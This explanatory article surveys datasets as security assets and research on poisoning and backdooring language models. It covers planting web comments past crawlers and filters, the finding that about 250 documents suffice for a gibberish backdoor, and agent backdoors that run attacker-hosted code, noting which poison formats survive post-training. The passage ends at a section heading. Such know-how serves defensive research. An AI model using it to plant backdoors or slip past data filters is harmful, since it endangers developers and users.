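# Datasets as security-sensitive parts of AI systems: raw data, encoded data, labels and metadata

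## The four parts of a dataset and why they are guarded

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to build a model, to test it, or to supply it with material while it runs. A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers collect examples rather than writing the decision rules themselves, as they would for ordinary software, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit the examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two steps: pretraining, one very large run on mostly web text, and post-training, a series of smaller stages that shape the result into a product.

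A model learns its rules from examples, so somebody who alters the examples can change what it learns. Security researchers use the term poisoning for adding or changing items in a dataset so that a model trained on it, or consulting it, misbehaves. A backdoor is a learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a message or a faint pattern over a picture. Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears.

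Poisoning is one of several ways to harm a dataset. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) follows international security standards in defining an asset as anything that has value to an organisation and therefore needs protection. Security practice looks at three properties of an asset: confidentiality (who can read it), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether its owner can still use it). A dataset can lose any of these in one part while the rest is unaffected. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), which presents a security analysis method from the chip maker Intel, names four parts: raw data, encoded data, labels and metadata.

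### One e-mail in four forms

Suppose a customer writes to her bank: "Someone stole my card this morning and has just taken £900. Please block it now." The bank keeps messages like this one to train a model that sorts its incoming post.

The raw data is the text as it arrived. Anyone who reads it learns that a particular customer lost her card on a particular morning, which is enough for a convincing fraudulent phone call. Anyone who can change it and enough messages like it decides what the model learns from, and a phrase added to many messages of one kind could become a trigger. The bank derives the other forms from the text, so if someone deletes it, the bank can't encode the message again with a better program or check whether the label was right.

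A model computes on numbers, so software turns the text into encoded data. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, puts the average at about four tokens for every three words, so the customer's fifteen words become roughly twenty tokens. Another program may turn the whole message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. Similar items have embeddings that are close together, so the embedding of this e-mail would be much closer to that of "my debit card has gone missing" than to that of a question about mortgage rates.

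Anyone with the vocabulary can turn tokens back into words. Embeddings may well reveal much of what a message said because they preserve its meaning, even though they look unreadable. A bank that protects its letters but not their embeddings is therefore taking a risk. Changing the encoded data also gives an attacker an advantage, because the machine uses the numbers while a human reviewer reads the text, which still looks normal. Deletion is the least serious threat to encoded data, since a bank that still has the text and the encoding program can compute the numbers again with some machine time.

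The label is the answer attached to the item, in this case "urgent", which a clerk chose. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes supervised learning as training on labelled data, with the algorithm fitting the model to the given answers. One label reveals little, but a complete set shows how the bank decides what to look at first, which a fraudster would like to know. A fraudster would gain even more by changing the labels. If enough reports of stolen cards are labelled "routine", the model learns to give such reports low priority, even though the e-mails themselves are unchanged. A bank that loses its labels has to pay people to read the messages again.

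Metadata is data about the data. Here it includes the sender's address, the time, the mailbox through which the message came, and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the text. The bank can compute the checksum again later, and if the two codes differ, the text has changed. Sender and time can identify the customer even if the bank has blacked out every name in the message. An attacker who can rewrite the source field can pass off a planted message as one from a trusted mailbox. The attacker can also replace the checksum along with the text, so a checksum stored beside the data it covers mainly catches accidents and clumsy intruders. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, therefore also recommends digital signatures. Whoever revises the data signs the revision with a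 key that an intruder should not have.

Losing metadata does harm even when all the messages are still there, which makes the loss easy to underrate. Suppose the bank discovers that fraudsters had been sending poisoned messages to one mailbox for a year. Without the source field, it can't pick out that mailbox's messages, so it must either keep the poisoned messages or throw away the whole collection. NSA lists missing metadata as a data-security risk in its own right, because people can't interpret data properly without knowing its structure, its purpose and how it was collected.

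### Training, validation, test and retrieval

What an attacker gets also depends on how the bank uses the e-mail. Kawamoto and colleagues distinguish three uses. The model learns from training data. Developers use validation data during training to compare settings, such as how large a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment. They use test data once, after training, to check the finished model. A fourth use has become common with language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a deployed model searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, for material to use in its answers. Kawamoto and colleagues leave retrieval stores out of their definition of a dataset, while Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues include them.

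A poisoned e-mail in the training set has no effect until the bank trains a model on it. After that, its effect is in the model's weights, and deleting the e-mail doesn't remove it. In the validation set, the same e-mail can only lead the developers to choose worse settings. Developers withhold the test set's labels, which form an answer key, so that the test measures ability and not recall. If the key leaks into the training data, a poor model can get a good score. Worse, an attacker who can rewrite the key can get the bank to approve a model that fails on exactly the messages he cares about. The NSA asks organisations to keep their training, validation and test sets from overlapping.

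A document planted in a retrieval store can affect the next answer without any training. If the bank can find the document, it can undo the damage by deleting it. The store is also more exposed to readers than a training archive, because it has to stay connected to a running system that is designed to repeat what it retrieves.

### The asset-centric threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do to a system. Engineers usually start from a known attack and check whether each of its steps would work on their product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead have engineers start from the weaknesses they have already found. For each weakness, they record which assets it affects and how much it lets an attacker control or observe them. Comparing these records with a catalogue of attacks and their minimum requirements then shows which attacks have become possible.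 This lets a specialist in storage hardware record weaknesses without knowing anything about machine learning, and nobody has to re-examine the whole product whenever someone publishes a new attack.

Their scheme has eight types of asset. In the bank's case they would be:

- *inputs*, such as a new e-mail waiting for the model's verdict;
- *outputs*, such as the verdict "urgent";
- *output details or explanations*, such as the model's confidence in that verdict;
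- the *dataset*;
- *model parameters*, which are the weights together with the intermediate values and updates that arise in use and in training;
- *validation or monitoring criteria*, the rules and thresholds by which the bank judges its data and its model;
- *validation or monitoring results*, for example a report that the model does badly on messages with many spelling mistakes;
- *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose, such as the size of the model or the speed of its training.

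An attacker can hold any of nine capabilities over an asset. Four of them refine confidentiality and four refine integrity; availability stays whole.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example with the bank's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A thief copies every message |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A contractor sees the batch she labels |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | An outsider questions the finished model to learn what it trained on |
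| Monitor | Observe whether and how often the system uses it | An outsider notices that the bank loads the archive every Sunday |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change anything, without constraint | An intruder with an administrator's rights rewrites texts and labels at will |
| Make limited changes | Change a part, or change it only within limits | A clerk alters some labels in his own batch and hopes nobody looks |
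| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Someone falsifies a quality report, and the bank discards good messages |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | A stranger sends the bank e-mails that end up in the archive |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | An intruder deletes the archive |

Stronger capabilities include weaker ones, so an intruder who can change everything can also read, add and delete data. A stranger who can only contribute data can influence and indirectly inspect only their own additions.

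For that reason, the Intel scheme places contributing near the bottom of its scale, below every form of reading except monitoring. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) gives an older ranking with only four steps, from weak to strong: read, inject, modify, corrupt. It ranks adding data above reading it. The two rankings seem to differ because they measure different things. Contributing gives an attacker few other powers, but it is enough for some of the most serious attacks, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating" for AI.

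Their breakdown of backdoor attacks shows that an attacker needs little access. To attack an image classifier that blocks offensive advertisements, he gets harmless-looking advertisements with a faint pattern into the training data, where they are labelled "benign". Later he lays the same pattern over an offensive advertisement to get it past the filter. At a minimum, he needs *contribute* access to the training dataset and *make limited changes* access to the finished system's inputs. He doesn't need to break in or see anyone else's data. He does need both kinds of access, because poisoning the training set doesn't help him if he can't afford to buy advertising space.

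#### From a part to the whole

A capability over part of an asset gives a capability over the whole, but typically a weaker one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply this rule to a dataset *D* that combines two sources, *D*₁ and *D*₂. An adversary controls the source of *D*₁, but people look at the items while labelling them, so his alterations must be subtle and he can only *make limited changes* to *D*₁. *D*₂ comes from a trusted source, and he can't even inspect it. Over *D* as a whole he can *contribute*, because he can add material through *D*₁ but can't see *D*₂. If *D*₁ is what strangers type into the bank's public web form and *D*₂ is correspondence from its branches, an adversary can poison the archive through the form even if the branches are perfectly secure.

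The grading involves some judgement. Elsewhere in the same work, arbitrary changes to a subset of the raw data count as *limited changes* to the dataset, a higher grade than *contribute*. The difference is presumably whether the attacker can change items the bank already holds or can only supply new ones. The scheme also doesn't measure quantities. It shows that a route exists from the web form to the dataset, but the number of hostile messages needed to change the model's behaviour would have to be found by experiment.

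An attacker's capabilities weaken again between dataset and model, because even arbitrary changes to the training data only influence the weights through the training algorithm. What an attacker can do also depends on the stage of work. While the bank assembles its data, every process that cleans or converts them needs write access, so a weakness in any of these processes threatens the dataset's integrity. Training needs only read access, and a careful bank can enforce that. Augmentation software is an exception, because it makes temporary variants of the examples just before they reach the model. An attacker inside that software can make crude changes with little risk of detection, because developers rarely keep the variants. Storing them would require a fresh copy of the dataset for every pass over the data. After deployment, attackers can no longer reach the training data directly, but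 a model memorises some of them and can reveal them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name the four parts of a dataset but analyse whole asset types, because the parts depend on the particular system, while a catalogue of attacks written for whole types works for any product. This approach loses detail that matters especially for datasets. A stranger who can write e-mails and a clerk who can assign labels both have some power over "the dataset", but they can do quite different things, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. NIST's taxonomy of six attacker capabilities lists control over training data separately from a limit on control over labels. This distinction defines clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the item but somebody else honestly labels it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also go below the level of types in their own case study, a system that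 answers questions from company documents. They treat its database of embeddings as a separate asset and list what follows if an attacker can read it (he extracts sensitive embeddings), write to it (he poisons it) or only contribute new entries.

### Dataset first or weights first

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset "the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI/ML system". They give one reason, that AI is computation driven by data, and do not compare the dataset with the weights. One can still make a decent case for their ranking.

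The obvious reason to guard datasets is that models learn their decision logic from data, as NSA puts it, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Many developers also start from a model that somebody else has trained, and NSA warns that corrupt data used to train the original model can compromise models built from it too.

Datasets also hold material that was sensitive before it was used for training, such as letters to a bank or a company's e-mail, chat and technical records. A leak harms a customer who wrote to the bank about a missing card, even if the bank never trains a model.

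Larger datasets are harder to check. RAND repeats a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 language model, on more than ten terabytes of data. At six bytes a word and 250 words a minute, one person would need over twelve thousand years to read ten terabytes of text. Developers therefore filter by machine, but the NSA describes filtering at this scale as a best-effort endeavour for which nobody can yet prescribe a precise method. It advises against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean.

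Many parties may also handle a dataset before training starts, including collectors, labelling firms, cloud hosts and outside validators. Kawamoto and colleagues treat each of them as a potential attacker who could contaminate or disclose the data. A developer can therefore lose data through a supplier even if its own servers are well guarded.

Finally, a poisoned model is hard to repair. During training, developers can try to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean ones, but NSA notes that this does not help a model that has already been trained. Such a model may need retraining, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe as costly and complex enough that some defenders will prefer to keep using the suspect model and check its answers against a second model or an independent sensor.

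The rival view is that protecting the weights matters most, and RAND argues for it in its study of how to secure them. Weights are the combined product of the expensive parts of AI development, which are data, computing power and improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has only the dataset still needs that money, and the engineers, to produce a model. A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but he may be able to infer it from the weights. He also needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. He can then use the finished model without restrictions or monitoring.

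RAND's other reason for concentrating on weights is that they are easier to protect. Few people need to read them in full, so a developer can keep them in a few places behind interfaces that resist copying, and their size makes a theft easier to notice. Training data often come from public web pages or commercial sellers, and the developer never had exclusive control of them. This is a good argument about where a security budget will achieve most, but a weaker one about which asset matters most, because an asset can be both important and hard to guard. It also applies unevenly across datasets. A stolen copy of public web pages reveals no secrets, whereas a small post-training set with answers written by paid experts is valuable, private and easy to steal.

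Much of the dispute disappears once the security property at stake is specified. RAND deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and sets aside both the integrity of models and the confidentiality of training data. The case for putting the dataset first rests mostly on integrity. A developer could consistently believe that theft of the weights is the worst threat to its secrets and that poisoning of the data is the worst threat to its product. The two sides still disagree about theft, where the answer probably depends on the owner. A frontier AI company that trains on public text has the most to lose if its weights are stolen. A bank that adapts a freely downloadable model seems to have more to lose if its data is stolen, because its customers' letters are still secret, while RAND itself sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has made public.

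A later RAND study complicates the ranking further. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". But they argue that certain know-how, including better ways of selecting and cleaning data, can be worth more than any single model because its holder can apply it to successive generations of models. A thief benefits only with the computing power, data and talent to exploit it. Their definition of know-how includes methods for curating a dataset but not the raw dataset itself, so the study doesn't estimate the value of the data.

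## Planted web pages: how few documents can change a language model

A person who publishes a web page or comments on someone else's can *contribute* to a language model's pretraining text, much as a stranger can contribute to the bank's archive through its web form.

Whether an attacker can change a language model by planting web pages depends on how many planted documents the model must train on before it behaves differently, and on what share of the planted documents reach the training set. Researchers have measured these two numbers separately, and either one is misleading without the other.

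### 250 documents at every size

Before 2025, pretraining experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, 0.1% in one case. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it to reach the same percentage, and the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

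The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (here, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended as the best use of computing power. The smallest model therefore got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest corpus held 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

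The backdoor was crude, designed to make a model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

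The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

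Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. In models of all sizes, the backdoor emerged at a similar stage of training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined success, and their share mattered little. However, training algorithms adjust the weights after each batch of examples, and the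 attack took more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The team suspects that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive adjustments, so extra examples within one adjustment are partly wasted. This should rarely help a defender, since planted web pages would normally end up far apart in the training order.

The pattern also held in post-training. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a dataset whose poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with compliant answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave the same result.

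The large amount of clean text doesn't dilute the poison, probably in part because it never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any dilution.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

If the number of documents an attack needs is constant, the 250 that work against the smallest model are also enough against the largest, and would be enough for a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the training data instead, it would take about 5,400 documents against the largest model. At the older rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need more than 150,000 documents of the same length for a 260-billion-token corpus and about six million for ten trillion tokens. A larger corpus also helps the attacker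 because it includes more websites where the documents can be planted.

A constant count also limits how much filtering helps. If an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents as far as a filter that removes 99% of them, 250 remain.

The models in this experiment had at most 13 billion parameters and were trained on at most 260 billion tokens, so assuming that the number of documents stays constant at the scale of today's leading models is an extrapolation. The number also applies to a particular behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

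For a different kind of damage, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. They train a poisoned model and a matching clean one, and define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

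In their training runs, the damage Δ was roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned data, C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number. This is surprising because, as they show, a smooth model of training gives an exponent of 2. In that model, a small share of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the error, where the slope is close to zero, so the move raises the error by an amount proportional to ε². Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. A fractional exponent means that something about the problem isn't smooth.

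Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. Raising the cap preserves more of the clean signal, and the lost part shrinks as τ^(−β). But a higher cap also gives each poisoned example more influence, so the distortion from poison grows as ε·τ^γ. (β and γ describe how quickly each effect changes.) The two effects balance when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), where both are proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage is proportional to the square of that quantity, so its exponent is 2β/(β+γ), which is less than 2 and need not be a whole number.

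Halder and colleagues then solve a simplified regression problem exactly. They find that damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) if the number of dimensions rises in proportion to the number of samples, and as ε^(2−2/q) if data are plentiful, where q describes how heavy the tail is. For q = 4, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second. They acknowledge that the link from this simplified problem to real language models is a hypothesis, and their training runs used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

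They did not measure backdoors, so their theory neither supports nor contradicts the constant count. If the power law holds at very small shares, 250 documents in a huge corpus should barely affect a model's general quality, even if the backdoor works. A developer who only checks whether the new model is worse overall would then miss the backdoor.

### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the corpus, whereas a real attacker's documents must get past a crawler (the program that collects web pages), a text-extraction tool and several filters. Earlier work had looked at expired web addresses and edits to Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through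 reader comments on articles and blog posts, which are found across far more of the web.

They split the attacker's chance of success into three parts:

P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first part, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in archived copies with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard extraction tool. It kept 71.9% of them. (They worked on copies to avoid harming live websites.)

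The third part used the filters behind Dolma 3. Rules about such things as length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A language filter kept 40.4% of what remained, since the corpus is meant to be English, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together that makes 5.5%. The whole estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

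and an attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the corpus must try about 190,000 pages.

The attack is less laborious than 190,000 attempts may sound, because most of them end at once on pages without comments. The attacker would post about 6,300 comments, and a script can do both the searching and the posting. However, the 3.4% includes pages where a visitor needs an account to comment. In a breakdown by platform, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, allowed comments without an account. If only those pages are usable, and the filters treat them like the others, the attacker needs about 820,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Bot defences that don't show up in an archived page would raise the number further.

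The filters remove most pages, but they don't single out the planted ones. They score whole pages, so a short comment under a decent article benefits from the article's score. Pages with their original comments got through the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not get through significantly more often. Whether a comment got through seems to have depended mostly on the page around it.

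The figure of 190,000 combines results from two experiments that used different kinds of text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained long runs of gibberish, while the comments in the other experiment were a few dozen words of fluent English. Nobody has shown that 250 surviving comments of this length would install a backdoor. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it takes to get text into a corpus, but a weaker guide to how that text affects a model.

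Buying advertisements fails as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Advertising networks usually load an advertisement only after a browser has opened the page, and Common Crawl stores the page as it is before that happens. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does load advertisements, about three quarters of the slots held content in a frame that the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

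### What rewriting and later training remove

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training to clean up messy prose. This removes some poisons much more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase, in the style of Wikipedia, pages whose planted text had already passed every filter. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. In text meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful answers survived in 70%. A fluent claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%.

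Rewriting would therefore destroy almost all of the gibberish that the 250-document result depends on. It is much less effective against planted opinions, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them.

Graf and colleagues propose other defences that depend on knowing where text came from. An extraction tool could separate comments from the main article, then discard them or filter them more strictly. A developer could give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare two snapshots of a page and treat text added between them with suspicion. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how quickly anyone can post.

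The effect of poisoned documents still has to last through the rest of training. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this persistence and treat it separately from attack success rate, since an attack can score well on one measure and badly on the other. When Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching model at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

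Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text can change a model's opinions. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company in each of three pairs, such as two car makers. They then measured how often a model rated a statement favouring that company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without the planted text did so 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The figure rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

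The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, as a developer would to make a chatbot. The two poisoned models fell to 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. Larger models lost more of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. Planted comments without question-and-answer labels, which are the hardest kind to filter out, left no measurable effect in the largest model. On this evidence, planted comments can shift a freshly pretrained model quite easily but have only a small effect on the chatbot built from it.

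### Backdoors that survive in an agent

Experiments with a different kind of behaviour had less reassuring results. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by issuing commands that a computer executes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. Because the program stays on the attacker's server, the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the model again.

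They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a widely used public corpus of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments. They then trained the models only on clean data, first on examples of good answers to imitate, then on human preferences between answers, and finally on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

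Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. In one, each document showed a conversation in which an assistant misbehaved. In the other, ordinary technical prose presented the connection between the trigger and the command as an established fact. The prose was far more effective. With the more successful of the two triggers, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with sample conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned way of replying but doesn't correct a false belief. If so, searching the corpus for fake conversations targets the weaker attack.

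The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary-string trigger is harmless text that can appear without the attacker's help, in this case any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company could set it off by asking for help with her own files.

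The team gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 replies to each. The headline figures use Pass@32, which counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of its 32 replies contains the malicious command. Pass@1 is the share of individual replies that contain it. The table shows both measures at the end of training for poison written as prose, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

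| Parameters | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a popular product, but Pass@1 measures what happens on a single request. By that measure, the attack still succeeds in about one reply in two for the largest model and the ordinary string.

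The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably overstates the difference between the triggers. The requests with file paths asked the agent to set up a system, sometimes with a remote script, so a command that downloads and runs something was close to what the user wanted. The team tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The controls without a trigger used only those unrelated tasks. Testing the same models on set-up requests that mention another company's path would be useful.

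The poisoning clearly created a backdoor. Models trained without poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of replies to the unrelated tasks when the trigger was absent. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size before post-training, so a routine evaluation would not reveal the backdoor.

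Success rose with model size here, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted opinion. The difference may come from what the clean training covers. A chatbot plausibly learns how to compare two car makers from thousands of polite, balanced conversations, but those conversations don't contain the trigger, so they don't change the chatbot's response to it. No experiment has tested this explanation.

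This attack seems to need many more documents than the gibberish one. Poison at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is about half a million short documents. In a series of single runs with the rare string and the largest model, Pass@32 fell from 20.0% with that amount of poison to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. With 250 documents, which was enough to install gibberish in every model of the earlier study, Pass@32 was 0.0% at every model size the team tried, so the attack had no lasting effect.

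The results at higher doses don't show that the number of documents needed stays constant either. In another single run, 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus of 40 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a Pass@32 of 20.8%, far above the 0.8% from the same number in the larger model and corpus. The difference could be due to dilution or chance, and single runs aren't enough to tell which, especially as runs with identical settings varied widely.

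Based on Graf and colleagues' estimate, getting 2,500 documents into a corpus through comments would take roughly 1.9 million attempts, and getting half a million in would take roughly 380 million. An attacker with his own websites could avoid comment forms but would still have to get his pages past the crawler and the filters.

Much remains untested at the scale of the leading models, which are orders of magnitude larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but this is a guess based on attack success rising across three model sizes. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows whether the backdoor would survive it. The planted command was always the same string. A backdoor that adapts to the machine it runs on, or that adds subtle flaws to the code an agent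 writes, might be harder to plant.

Since no developer can be sure that web text is clean, Hu and colleagues have more confidence in controls on the running agent. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent has to execute a command, and other software can inspect that command first. An operator can also run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions or require a person to approve risky commands.

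### Poison Fountain and deliberate public poisoning

Some people already poison web text openly to protest against AI companies that collect it. Poison Fountain, a web service that appeared in December 2025, supplies faulty text and code for crawlers to collect. Participating website owners set up their servers to forward AI crawlers' requests to the service, which generates new content for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this content in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and tried to trace it into training data.

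They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds of those contained at least one defect, such as a false fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. One fluent sports report, for instance, described a match involving a baseball team that doesn't exist. This attack aims to make models worse in general, unlike a backdoor. The output has no trigger and teaches no single behaviour, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to it. Halder and colleagues' question about the share of poison in the whole corpus is more relevant.

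So far that share appears to be tiny. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. They identified only one independent site passing on Poison Fountain's output, and it did not appear in the archive. The search could have missed websites that relay the service without saying so.

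Zhang and colleagues also looked for such material in FineWeb. They scanned the parts built from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from a protest tool. It came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. They found nothing from Poison Fountain, but the version of FineWeb they searched contains crawls only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search cannot show whether its material can enter the dataset.

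Filtering would not reliably keep out Poison Fountain's output. The team ran the output through copies of four public filtering pipelines. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, let through 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, and barely changed the share of defective files. That test assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers drew on repositories, not web pages.

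For text, the result depended on the pipeline. The pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. Most of the rejections came from a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter, and even the strict pipelines did not reject text for its errors. The rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's imitation of it. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of the genuine documentation.

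Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect on a model is unknown. Because Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, a list of known bad texts is useless for removing its output. The team identified the 14 documents through the crawl records, which give the address each page came from. A developer who has kept that address with each document can delete everything from a known source of poison.

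## Image collections published as lists of web addresses

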